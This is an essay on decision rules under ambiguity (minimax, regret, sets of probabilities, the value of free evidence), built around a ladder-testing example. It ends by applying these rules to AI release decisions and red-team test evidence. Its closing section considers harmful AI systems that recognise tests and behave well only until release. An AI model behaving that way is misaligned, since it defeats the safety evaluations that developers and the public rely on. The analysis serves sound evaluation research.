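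In a well-known example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet against red than against blue. No single probability fits both choices, since the first implies that the chance of blue is below 1/3 and the second that it is above 1/3. A set of probabilities in which the chance of blue runs from 0 to 2/3 fits both, if people judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. That chance is 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on blue, and 2/3 for a bet against red and 1/3 for a bet against blue.

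### The ladder with an upper bound

Suppose the ladder's owner will say only that the chance of a defect, q, is somewhere between 0 and an upper bound b. The expected payoffs of three strategies, using the free test that passes 95% of sound ladders and 5% of defective ones, are

- use the ladder untested: 1 − 11q
- use it only if it passes: 0.9 − 2.35q
- replace it whatever the test shows: −1

No strategy does better with a defective ladder than with a sound one, so the worst probability in the set is always b. The owner therefore acts exactly like a Bayesian who puts the chance of a defect at b. Using the ladder untested is best if b is below 0.1/8.65, or about 1.2%. Replacing it whatever the test shows is best if b is above 1.9/2.35, or about 81%. Between those bounds the owner follows the test. (Without a test, the owner would use the ladder if b were below 2/11, or about 18%, and otherwise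 replace it.)

| Upper bound on the chance of a defect | Lowest expected payoff, used untested | Used only if it passes | Always replaced | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.88 | −1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.78 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 20% | −1.20 | 0.43 | −1 | 1.43 |
| 40% | −3.40 | −0.04 | −1 | 0.96 |
| 80% | −7.80 | −0.98 | −1 | 0.02 |
| 95% | −9.45 | −1.33 | −1 | 0 |
| 100% | −10.00 | −1.45 | −1 | 0 |

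The last row is Savage's original example. An owner with a bound of 95% also ignores this test, but would not ignore a better one. Using a sound ladder gains 2 compared with replacing it, and using a defective one loses 9, so the owner uses the ladder after any result that is more than

4.5 × b / (1 − b)

times as likely to come from a sound ladder as from a defective one. A pass is 19 times as likely, two passes are 361 times as likely and three are 6,859 times as likely. With a bound of 95% the owner needs two passes, and with 99.9% three are enough. Only when b is exactly 1 does no amount of fallible testing suffice. The owner in Savage's example ignores evidence because they refuse to rule out a near-certain defect, and ruling it out even slightly is enough to make good evidence count.

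The bound also removes most of the difference between the two forms. If b is below 81%, both forms give the same strategy. Above that, an owner who follows the payoff form replaces the ladder, while one who follows the regret form still uses it after 85% of passes.

### Unlikely states and evidence from elsewhere

A set of probabilities can limit the effect of one troublesome state without specifying the probabilities of the others. Under the regret form, the test became worthless once the owner considered a hidden defect that always passes it. Suppose the owner knows only that the chance of this defect is at most 1%. The largest expected regret with the test then falls from 1.64 to 0.46, and the test is worth 1.18, almost as much as when there was no hidden defect. The same limit helps under the payoff form in the rescue where the gutter might break. If the chance of a break is at most 1%,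 following the test guarantees an expected payoff of −1.53, compared with −6 for always discarding the ladder.

In the original rescue, an owner following the payoff form discarded the ladder after nearly three in ten passes. If the chance of a defect is at most 90%, the owner no longer discards the ladder after a pass. In Wald's terms, the owner chooses at random after a pass only if Nature sets the chance of a defect at about 94%, which the bound rules out.

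Policy makers who rely on foreign evidence can limit the probabilities they consider in a similar way. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) uses a set that fixes the probabilities for a policy's effect in the study but leaves open how the effect at home relates to it. In a simple case from Lim's *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), the effect abroad is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the effect at home is within 1 of it. A study reports the right sign with probability p.

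Without any probabilities, a policy maker following the payoff form never adopts the policy unless the study is infallible, because the effect at home could be −3. With the 50–50 probabilities for the effect abroad, the worst case is an effect at home of −3 when the policy fails abroad and 1 when it succeeds. Adopting after a favourable report has an expected payoff of

½ × p × 1 − ½ × (1 − p) × 3 = 2p − 1.5

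so the policy maker acts on the study if it is right more than three quarters of the time. Lim also considers a smaller set, in which the differences between the countries average out to zero. The lowest expected payoff is then p − ½, and any study that does better than chance is worth following.

In all these calculations, the person chooses a strategy before seeing the result. Lim treats that as the benchmark, although someone who applies the rule again after seeing the result may choose differently.

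### Weighting the best and worst cases

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another compromise, which scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest payoffs. If w is the weight on the lowest payoff, using the ladder untested scores 1 − 11w, following the test scores 0.9 − 2.35w, and replacing the ladder scores −1. These are the Bayesian's formulas with w in place of q, so the owner follows the test if w is between about 1.2% and 81%, even though w measures caution rather than how often ladders are defective. Ken Binmore argues in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* that unequal weights would be irrational. With equal weights, the owner follows the test.

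This success depends on there being only two states. If the list of states also includes the hidden defect, following the test has the same lowest payoff as using the ladder untested, −10, and a slightly lower highest payoff. The owner then ignores the test whatever the weight w and however rare the defect, using the ladder if w is below 18% and replacing it otherwise.

The trouble comes from looking only at the extremes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains how Hurwicz derived that restriction from conditions that seem harmless. One is that it should not matter which states have which payoffs. Another is that splitting a state in two should not matter if neither option distinguishes the halves. Suppose two options pay (0, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 0) in three states. Neither option distinguishes the last two states, so those states can be merged,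 leaving (0, 10) and (10, 0), which must be equally good because only the order differs. For the same reason, (10, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 10). So (0, 10, 10) must be no better than (0, 0, 10), although it pays 10 more in the middle state and the same in the others. The conditions therefore contradict the principle of admissibility.

### A best guess with a limit on the damage

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed considering only strategies whose worst case is within a chosen margin of the minimax strategy's. From these, the chooser picks the one with the best average result under a best-guess probability.

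The best guarantee for the ladder is −1. Suppose the owner's best guess is a 5% chance of a defect. With a margin of zero, they never use the ladder. With a margin of 0.1, they use it after 22% of passes, and with a margin of 0.45, they use it after every pass. A better test now helps too. If the owner runs the test twice, a margin of 0.1 is more than enough for them to use every ladder that passes both times.

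The limit matters most when the guess is confident. A Bayesian who puts the chance of a defect at one in a thousand would skip the free test and risk an expected payoff of −10. An owner with the same guess and a margin of 0.45 follows the test. By their own guess, this lowers their expected payoff by only 0.09, and it raises the lowest expected payoff from −10 to −1.45.

But the hidden defect is a problem here too. An owner with a 5% guess and a margin of 0.45 could use only one in twenty of the ladders that pass, because the limit applies to every listed state, however improbable. One common way to build a set of probabilities around a best guess, *ε-contamination*, avoids this problem. It gives the guess a weight of 1 − ε and lets the remaining weight ε go to any probabilities. With a 5% guess and an ε of 0.2, the chance of a defect is at most 24%, and the owner follows the original test.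 They would ignore the test only if ε were above about 0.8.

### Where does the bound come from?

Bayesians object that a person who can set a bound has already made the difficult judgement and might as well state a probability. Savage gave an argument of this kind, which he credited to Max Woodbury. Suppose the owner is unsure about the chance of a defect but can say how likely each value is. If they consider every value from 0 to 20% equally likely, the average is 10%, and they would make the same decision if they had simply said 10%. Savage also criticised writers who let people treat sufficiently improbable events as impossible but otherwise avoided personal probabilities. He called this "unnecessarily timid", since it accepts subjective judgement while trying to use as little of it as possible. The same criticism could apply to someone who sets a bound but won't state a probability.

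The more basic argument rests on Savage's axioms. Pawitan and Lee write in *On rereading Savage* (2021) that anyone who accepts them must treat all uncertainty like ordinary probability. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), the economist John Harsanyi considered the essential axioms absolutely compelling for serious policy decisions. One of them is the sure-thing principle, under which an outcome that two options share should not affect the choice between them. The usual choices in Ellsberg's urn violate it. Adding the same prize for yellow turns a bet on blue into a bet against red and a bet on red into a bet against blue, yet people's preference between the two reverses.

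Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, admit that the worst-case rule violates this principle, which they find very reasonable. They reply that consistency is only part of rationality. A person who remains certain that smoking is harmless, whatever the evidence, can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. They also think it irrational for a government to go to war because it arbitrarily chose 90% as the chance that another country will soon have nuclear weapons, when choosing 20% would have led it to keep the peace. When the evidence supports no particular number, they see a conflict between being consistent and having reasons for one's beliefs, and they doubt that any choice is perfectly rational.

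Savage conceded part of this. He could give only a rough probability that the next president would be a Democrat, and a footnote in the 1972 edition calls a set of probabilities a "tempting" way to represent such unsure opinions. Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* stresses that Savage considered Bayesian theory strictly valid only in a "small world", where a person can always think through the possible consequences of a choice before making it.

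The Bayesian's complaint is also weaker than it seems, because using a set of probabilities is not equivalent to using a single cautious one. An owner whose set runs from 0 to 20% decides whether to climb as if the chance of a defect were 20%. But the same owner would decline a bet that cost 1 and paid 10 if the ladder was defective, as if the chance were 0. A Bayesian who believed the chance was 20% would accept the bet.

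A bound can also come from data that do not support a single number. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, uses the term "Law of Decreasing Credibility" for the principle that a conclusion is less credible the stronger the assumptions behind it. His simplest example is missing data. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a batch of ladders for inspection, 30% never come back, and 5% of the rest turn out to be defective. The defective share of the whole batch is then between 3.5%, if all the missing ladders are sound, and 33.5%, if they are all defective. Those bounds require no assumption about the missing ladders. To get a single figure, 5%, the manufacturer would have to assume that the missing ladders have the same defect rate as the others, though people may have thrown away the broken ones.

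If the owner of a ladder from this batch has no test, the right choice depends on the assumption. At 5% they should use the ladder, but with a bound of 33.5% they should replace it under the payoff form. If they have the test, they should follow its result in either case. Using the bound, they would ignore the test only if more than about 80% of the ladders were missing. A Bayesian and a defender of sets can therefore disagree about the principle and still make the same choice, provided the test is good enough and neither considers a defect nearly certain.

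Several bounds together can be more informative than any one alone. In one of Manski's examples, records from three doctors put patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must be between 50% and 60%. This follows from the second and third ranges alone, although the first is the narrowest.

Critics complain that such bounds are often too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, later dismissed it for roughly that reason. Manski thinks researchers who get a wide bound should admit that they cannot draw a stronger conclusion. He points to climate science, where several dozen groups run different models and nobody has found a reliable way to pick the best. He recommends that policy makers treat each credible model as possibly correct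 and choose a policy by minimax regret.

That advice does not help the ladder's owner when the evidence supports no useful bound. The inspection figures apply only if the owner's ladder resembles those in the batch. For a new design that nobody has inspected, the only bound that needs no assumptions runs from 0 to 100%, and the payoff form then ignores every fallible test. An owner who wants a passed test to affect the decision must rule out defect probabilities near 100% on other grounds, such as experience with similar designs, and must defend that judgement without data on the new design.

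## Can a cautious decision maker do better by refusing free information?

In the calculations so far, the ladder's owner decides before running the test what to do after each result. An owner who plans like this can't lose by accepting a free test, because one of the available plans is to ignore it. But people often hear the evidence first and choose afterwards. Choosing afterwards can make free evidence harmful for someone who guards against the worst of a set of probabilities, though the timing of the choice makes no difference for a Bayesian.

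### Why a Bayesian never expects to lose by looking

By Good's theorem, a Bayesian never lowers their expected payoff by looking at free evidence before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), although Janina Hosiasson had proved the main result in 1931.

Let a\* be the option with the highest expected payoff before looking. After any result e, the Bayesian updates and picks the best option, which by the updated probabilities is at least as good as a\*. Averaging over the possible results gives

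Σ P(e) × max over a of E[u(a) | e] ≥ Σ P(e) × E[u(a\*) | e] = E[u(a\*)]

The left side is what the Bayesian expects from looking first, and the right side is what they expect from choosing at once. The equality holds because a Bayesian's updated expectations always average to the original expectation. Looking is strictly better if some possible result would make another option better than a\*.

The proof assumes that looking is free and doesn't change the states or payoffs. A medical test violates this assumption if an insurer raises the patient's premium for taking it. The proof also assumes that people are certain to update by Bayes' theorem. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that they have good reasons to doubt this, and that such doubts can make it rational to refuse free and relevant evidence. Suppose a Bayesian owner puts the chance of a defect at 5%. Following the 95%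 test then raises their expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.78. But if the owner thinks there is more than about a 16% chance that they will react to the result backwards, climbing after a failure and replacing the ladder after a pass, they do better not to look.

Finally, the proof needs a single exact probability for each state. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008), among others, have examined what happens to Good's argument when its assumptions fail.

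### A free answer that spoils a good bet

Suppose a friend has tossed a fair coin out of sight and offers a bet that pays 12 for heads and loses 10 for tails. Betting has an expected payoff of 1 and declining pays 0, so a person who hears nothing more should bet.

Before the person decides, the friend offers to tell them whether the coin matches a card in a sealed envelope. The card has heads or tails printed on it and is unrelated to the coin. The person has no idea how likely the card is to be heads, so their set contains every probability r from 0 to 1.

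The coin and the card match half the time, whatever r is. If they match, the coin is heads exactly when the card is, so the updated chance of heads is r. If they don't match, it is 1 − r. So after either answer from the friend, the chance of heads, which was exactly ½, can be anything from 0 to 1.

Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) discuss a similar case from Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. A person who sees the first toss then has no idea how likely the second is to be heads. Grünwald and Halpern think dilation can be a quite reasonable change of opinion but interacts badly with a worst-case rule.

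In the coin bet, the worst expected payoff from betting is −10 after either answer, so the person declines and gets 0. They can work this out before the friend speaks, so they would pay up to 1 not to hear the answer.

No Bayesian whose probability is in the set would pay anything to avoid the information. One who thinks r is 0.9 would bet only after a match and expect 4.9. One who thinks r is ½ would bet after either answer and expect 1, the same as without the information. The expected payoff is at least 1 for every value of r. The cautious person is therefore paying to avoid information that is harmless under every probability they take seriously.

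The regret form of the rule is affected less. After either answer, a person who follows it bets with probability 6/11, which lowers the expected payoff from 1 to about 0.55.

### Planning in advance or choosing afresh

The person could instead choose a strategy before the friend answers.

| Strategy | Expected payoff if r = 0 | If r = ½ | If r = 1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet after either answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
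| Bet only after a match | −5 | 0.5 | 6 | −5 |
| Bet only after a mismatch | 6 | 0.5 | −5 | −5 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to bet regardless of the friend's answer, and the regret form leads to the same plan. But once the person has heard the answer and updated, the worst-case rule favors declining, whichever answer they heard. They therefore know in advance that they will want to abandon the plan.

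Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining a bookie who picks the worst probability in the set. If a person plans in advance, the bookie must fix r before the friend speaks. If the person chooses afresh after hearing the answer, the bookie can also wait for it, then set r at 0 after a match and at 1 after a mismatch. The two games are the same for a Bayesian, because the bookie has only one probability to pick.

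The second bookie's choices cannot both be right, because together they would make tails certain, and the person knows that the coin is fair. So by choosing afresh, the person guards against a possibility they have already ruled out. This seems to me the best argument for planning in advance.

 Lim proves a general version: choosing afresh is equivalent to planning against an enlarged set, which may contain probabilities that the person had excluded.

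Lim's example is the policy whose effect abroad is either −2 or 2, with the differences between the countries averaging out to zero. Under the original set, always adopting the policy has an expected payoff of zero. But taking the worst case after each possible report and averaging the two gives 1 − 2p, where p is the chance that the study is right. For a 90% accurate study, this is −0.8. A more accurate study therefore makes always adopting the policy look worse, even though the study doesn't change the policy's effect.

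There are also arguments for choosing afresh. Someone who hears "match" and sticks to the plan is making a bet that, as far as they can now tell, might be almost certain to lose. Lim grants that choosing afresh is usually easier to compute and never leaves people with a plan they no longer want to carry out. Seidenfeld, whose 2004 paper Grünwald and Halpern discuss in their earlier work, saw the willingness to pay for ignorance as a flaw in choosing afresh, and the conflict as a problem for minimax rules in general. The statistician Thomas Augustin thought both sides had sound arguments. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, treat the value of free evidence to people with imprecise probabilities as a puzzle.

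In practice, the person can hear the friend's answer and still avoid the loss by placing the bet first. Refusing to hear the answer makes sense only for someone who must leave the choice open and expects to abandon the plan.

Not every set of probabilities leads to this conflict. An owner who puts the chance of a defect between 0 and 20%, and knows the test's pass rates, makes the same choices whether she decides before or after seeing the result, because 20% is the worst case before the test and after either result. In the coin bet, however, the worst value of r depends on the answer.

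### Tests of unknown reliability

The best plan for the coin bet is to ignore the friend's answer, which is an instance of a general result. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern consider someone who knows the exact probability of each outcome but nothing about how a signal relates to the outcome. This person's set of possible distributions contains every joint distribution of signal and outcome that fits the known probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the signal is then minimax optimal among strategies fixed in advance.

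The reasoning is short. One distribution in the set makes the signal irrelevant, and under that distribution no strategy does better than the option that was best to begin with. No strategy can therefore guarantee more than that option's expected payoff. Always choosing the option guarantees exactly this amount, since its payoff does not depend on the signal. (Nature made the test of the ladder with a hidden defect useless in a similar way, by mixing the defects.)

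In one of their examples, a doctor learns a patient's address before deciding whether the patient has flu or tuberculosis. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor doesn't know which. Suppose 5% of such patients have tuberculosis and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. A doctor who ignores the address diagnoses flu and is wrong 5% of the time. If the doctor instead updates on the address and then guards against the worst case, the result is a coin toss, which is wrong half the time.

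The same applies to a ladder test with unknown pass rates. Suppose the owner knows that 10% of ladders like theirs are defective. Using the ladder untested has an expected payoff of −0.1, compared with −1 for replacing it. If a stranger offers a test that might be excellent, useless or misleading, the best plan is to use the ladder whatever the result. An owner who decided afresh after seeing the result would replace the ladder whether it passed or failed, and so would give up as much as 0.9 in expected payoff to avoid the test.

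The test can be useful even if the owner knows little about it. If they know only that it passes at least 80% of sound ladders and at most 40% of defective ones, following it guarantees an expected payoff of 0.08. That is better than using the ladder untested, and the owner would follow the test whether they planned in advance or decided after seeing the result. Grünwald and Halpern note that, in general, when someone only partly knows how a signal relates to what they are uncertain about, ignoring it may or may not be best, depending on the details.

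Past cases can supply that knowledge, though a small number of them may mislead. Grünwald and Halpern consider a person who sees a signal and predicts an outcome that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Wrongly predicting 1 gives a loss of 1.4, and wrongly predicting 0 gives a loss of 1. Someone who ignores the signal always predicts 0 and has an expected loss of 0.5. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over the possible links between signal and outcome, and has seen four earlier cases, has an expected loss about 14% higher if the signal is irrelevant. But if the signal always matches the outcome, the Bayesian always predicts correctly and avoids the entire 0.5 loss. A person concerned with regret therefore has reason to prefer the Bayesian's method, and Grünwald and Halpern accept that regret may sometimes be the more appropriate standard.

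Their result also requires that the payoffs do not depend on the signal. Suppose the loss from a wrong guess is 2 when the signal and the outcome differ, and 1 when they match. If each outcome has a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, the best plan is to guess the same as the signal a third of the time and the opposite two thirds of the time. This plan uses the signal, and its expected loss is 2/3 however the signal and the outcome are related. The condition matters for bets because an opponent who has seen the signal may set stakes that depend on it.

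### Several tests that may share their mistakes

A person may know how reliable each of several tests is without knowing how often they are wrong together. The earlier calculations for repeated tests of the ladder assumed independent errors, but two inspectors might misjudge the same crack for the same reason.

De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Merging of Information*, study a person who assigns an exact probability to each of two states, knows the accuracy of every test, and plans against the worst possible dependence between the tests. With two options, it is optimal to follow the test that would give the highest expected payoff on its own and ignore the others, even if they are free. In their example, a health authority has given someone both a molecular and an antigen test for COVID-19 and must decide whether to quarantine that person. If it knows nothing about how the tests'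 errors are related, it should use only one of the results.

Suppose the ladder has a 20% chance of being defective. The first test is the usual 95% test, and the second test passes 90% of sound ladders and 2% of defective ones.

| Strategy | Expected payoff with independent errors | With the worst dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the first test | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Follow the second test | 0.40 | 0.40 |
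| Use the ladder if it passes either test | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Use the ladder only if it passes both | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The owner follows the first test. If the chance of a defect were above about 27%, they would follow the second instead, because it misses fewer defective ladders. So the right test depends on the decision as well as on the tests.

Ignoring the second test means using a ladder that passed the first test but failed the second, even though the second catches 98% of defective ladders. This is less reckless than it sounds. In the worst case for the owner, every ladder that fails the first test also fails the second, and a ladder that fails only the second has about a 13% chance of being defective. The owner would replace a ladder only if that chance were above 18%, so the second result never changes the choice.

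An owner who chose afresh would instead replace such a ladder, because without knowing the dependence they could say only that its chance of being defective is between 7% and 20%. They would then use only ladders that pass both tests, which guarantees 0.32 instead of 0.43. Here too, someone who cannot stick to a plan does better by not hearing the second result.

With more than two options, several tests can be useful together. De Oliveira and colleagues give the example of an investor with two assets. One gains 2 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, and the other does the reverse. The investor also has two reports, each a better guide to a different asset. If the states are equally likely, using each report for its own asset guarantees an expected return of 1.3, however the reports are correlated, compared with 1.15 from the best use of one report. This works because the investor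 is making two separate decisions, each based on a single report.

### When better evidence is never worse

In the 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed how to compare tests without specifying a decision. One test is more informative than a second if adding random noise to the first test's results can reproduce the second's. Every Bayesian does at least as well with the more informative test, whatever their payoffs.

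The same is true of a cautious person who plans in advance, since they could always add the noise themselves. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) proves that information also has diminishing returns for such a person if they get the most useful experiment available for each amount of information.

More informative tests can be worse for a person who chooses afresh, as the coin bet shows. But Lim extends Blackwell's theorem to such people when their set of probabilities has a structure called *partially identified ambiguity*. They must have an exact probability for everything the data could reveal. For each possible result, they may have a set of probabilities for what remains unknown, but any probability in one set must be able to go with any probability in the others.

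The foreign policy example has this structure if the differences between the countries need not average out to zero. The policy maker then acts exactly like a Bayesian who gets −3 for adopting a policy that fails abroad and 1 for adopting one that succeeds, so by Good's theorem, free information cannot lower their expected payoff. The study is worth 0.3 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.5 if it is always right.

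The coin bet lacks this structure because the chance of heads is r after a match and 1 − r after a mismatch, so each determines the other. If the two could vary separately, the person could not know that the coin was fair, so they would decline the bet from the start and the friend's answer would do no harm. Lim's condition therefore prevents dilation by excluding the opinions that cause it. Lim concludes that people should choose afresh only when the condition holds, so those who know a lot about the outcome and nothing about the signal would have to plan in advance.

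Grünwald and Halpern reach a similar conclusion using *rectangularity*, a condition introduced by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. A set of probability distributions is rectangular if it contains every distribution made by combining one member's probabilities for the results with updated probabilities taken from any member for each result. If the set is rectangular and every result is possible, planning in advance and choosing afresh after seeing the result lead to the same decisions.

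Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, avoids dilation in another way, by changing what the decision maker observes. The decision maker sees the whole distribution of test results in a population, rather than one result, and guards against every distribution of states that could have produced those results. A test that is more informative in Blackwell's sense is then never worse, because it can only rule out distributions of states.

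Suppose a shop tests a very large batch of ladders before deciding whether to sell them. If there is only one kind of defect, the pass rate reveals the defective share exactly, even if the test passes 55% of sound ladders and 45% of defective ones. But suppose the test passes 95% of sound ladders and 5% of those with an ordinary defect, and some ladders may have a hidden defect that the test never catches. A pass rate of 95% could then mean that every ladder is sound, or that every ladder is defective, with 18 hidden defects for each ordinary one.

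Rosenthal proves that one test is at least as good as another for every such decision if and only if every change in the population that leaves the first test's results unchanged also leaves the second's unchanged. This criterion ranks some pairs of tests that Blackwell's comparison cannot. For example, a noisy test that lets the shop work out the shares of all three kinds of ladder ranks above one that identifies ordinary defects perfectly but never separates hidden defects from sound ladders. The ranking is of little use to the owner of a single ladder, who sees only one result, so the noise still matters.

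## What do the rules say about releasing an AI system after safety tests?

The developer of a new AI system has much the same choice as the owner of the ladder, with one extra option. The developer can release the system to everyone, withhold it, or release it to a limited group of users under supervision. The payoffs and pass rates in this example are invented.

| Payoff | System is harmful | System is safe |
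|---|---|---|
| Full release | −100 | 10 |
| Limited release | −20 | 6 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

Limited release prevents four fifths of the damage a harmful system would do and keeps three fifths of the benefit of a safe one. The developer has a free test that passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of harmful ones. For simplicity, we assume for now that the developer never picks an option at random.

### What each rule recommends

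| Strategy | Expected payoff if harmful | Expected payoff if safe | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Always limited release | −20 | 6 | −20 | 20 |
| Always full release | −100 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| Limited release only after a pass | −2 | 5.4 | −2 | 4.6 |
| Full release only after a pass | −10 | 9 | −10 | 10 |

A developer who follows the payoff form withholds the system whatever the test result, just as the ladder's owner replaced the ladder even when it passed.

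Under the regret form, a developer with no test also withholds, with a largest regret of 10. With the test, it gives limited release after a pass and withholds after a failure, which lowers the largest regret to 4.6. The test is therefore worth 5.4. Full release after a pass would be better only if the false-pass rate were below 4.6%, because its regret for a harmful system is 100 times that rate. (A developer willing to randomise would choose full release after 22% of passes and limited release after the rest, for a largest regret of 3.8.)

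The Bayesian's choice depends on the chance of harm before the test.

| Choice | Without a test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Below 4.8% | Below 31% | Below 0.6% |
| Limited release | 4.8% to 23% | 31% to 73% | 0.6% to 3.2% |
| Withhold | Above 23% | Above 73% | Above 3.2% |

A Bayesian who initially puts the chance of harm at 20% would choose limited release without the test and full release after a pass. That raises the expected payoff from 0.8 to 5.2. The regret form is more cautious here because it doesn't use the 20%. A developer who can say only that the chance of harm is at most 30% could apply the payoff form to that range of probabilities, and would also choose full release after a pass.

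### How good must the test be if the harm is greater?

Suppose fully releasing a harmful system does harm H, and limited release does a fifth as much. Under the regret form, full release after a pass requires a false-pass rate below 4.6/H, and limited release requires a rate below 50/H.

| Harm from full release | False-pass rate needed for full release | False-pass rate needed for limited release | Highest prior chance of harm at which a Bayesian would release after passing the 10% test |
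|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6% | 50% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 5% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.046% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00046% | 0.005% | 0.03% |

With a false-pass rate of 10%, a developer using the regret form stops releasing the system once the harm exceeds 500. If the developer can randomise, it would give limited release after 39% of passes when the harm is 1,000, but after only 5% when it is 10,000. As the harm grows without limit, neither minimax form permits release after any fallible test. A Bayesian developer also stops, unless the prior chance of harm falls as fast as the harm grows. But under the payoff form the developer refuses however small the harm is, while under the other two rules a good enough test can justify release for any finite harm.

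Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives how strong the evidence must be for a Bayesian developer to deploy a model rather than delay it. Suppose deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one. A developer who initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should deploy only if the test result is at least L times as likely to come from a safe model as from an unsafe one. In the example, L would be 10 if limited release were not available. A pass is nine times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, so this developer would narrowly decide to withhold the model.

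Kaur then works out how many prompts a test needs to provide such evidence. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, a model must get through 915 prompts without harmful output for the result to favour a rate of one harmful output in 200 prompts over a rate of one in 100. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it must get through 92,097. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur compares has 2,100 prompts. A model that gives harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none on a widely used suite of 520 prompts.

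With a false-pass rate of 59%, limited release after a pass would have a regret of about 12 if the system is harmful, so a developer using the regret form would withhold the system. The next table shows how many prompts the developer would need, assuming that a safe system always passes and that a harmful one produces harmful outputs independently at a fixed rate.

| Harm from full release | Rate of harmful outputs | Clean prompts needed for limited release | Clean prompts needed for full release |
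|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 3,218 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,519 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 32,188 |

Making the harm ten times worse adds about 2,300 prompts to each requirement, because every extra prompt cuts the false-pass rate by the same proportion. Both requirements grow tenfold if harmful outputs are ten times rarer. It is therefore much easier to make a test long enough for a more severe harm than for a rarer one.

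Real tests provide weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Test writers often produce many variations of the same prompt, and a model tends to treat them alike. Kaur calculates that if prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. A clean result also doesn't establish an upper limit on the harm from users' actual requests, unless the developer has reason to think those requests resemble the test.

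A skilled attacker can provide more evidence about a model than a long list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, people try to make a model misbehave in a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, which gives it the same error rates as the test in the example. Withstanding one such campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts when the dangerous model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000. If the attackers also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a pass would be only weak evidence that a model is acceptable. Under the regret form, the test in the example would then be worth 0.9 instead of 5.4, although its false-pass rate would be the same. Developers therefore need to know how often an attack succeeds against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones.

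### When withholding can also turn out badly

So far, withholding has had a payoff of 0. Suppose instead that the developer must pay customers 10 in compensation if it withholds a system that later proves safe, but owes nothing if the system proves harmful. Always withholding now has a lowest payoff of −10, while limited release after a pass has a lowest payoff of −2. A developer using the payoff form would therefore follow the test.

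It would not do so if withholding were equally bad in both states, as the general condition for ignoring evidence implies. This matters for an argument against delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. On this view, people now alive will die of age and disease unless much more capable AI finds cures.

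But if a developer withholds a system, those people die whether the system is harmful or safe. Suppose their deaths count as a loss of 40 and a safe system can prevent them.

| Payoff | System is harmful | System is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | −140 | 10 |
| Limited release | −60 | −10 |
| Withhold | −40 | −40 |

Withholding guarantees a payoff of −40, the best possible if the system is harmful, so a developer using the payoff form still withholds the system whenever it passes the tests. Similarly, a patient using the payoff form would refuse the operation however good the surgeon's record, because dying on the operating table is slightly worse than dying of the disease some months later.

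Under the regret form, Bostrom's point raises the regret of withholding a safe system from 10 to 50. The developer then chooses limited release if there has been no test and full release after a pass, with a largest regret of 10. A Bayesian would also choose full release after a pass if the prior chance of harm were below about 69%. Someone who accepts Bostrom's premises can therefore reject the conclusion by using the payoff form, but would have to refuse the surgery as well.

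The argument's premises are narrower than its popular form suggests. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people who already exist, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on its specific numbers. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course under many assumptions is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, rather than release the system as soon as possible. Such a pause would leave time for tests.

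### Systems that behave well only when tested

Some harmful systems might recognise the test and behave well until release, and these would always pass. With the original payoffs, limited release of such a system has a regret of 20, compared with 10 for withholding a safe one. Under the regret form, the developer therefore withholds the system whatever the result and would pay nothing for the test, like the ladder's owner when there could be a hidden defect. The Bayesian with a 20% prior chance of harm reacts less strongly, switching from full to limited release after a pass if more than about 9% of harmful systems would hide the harm until release.

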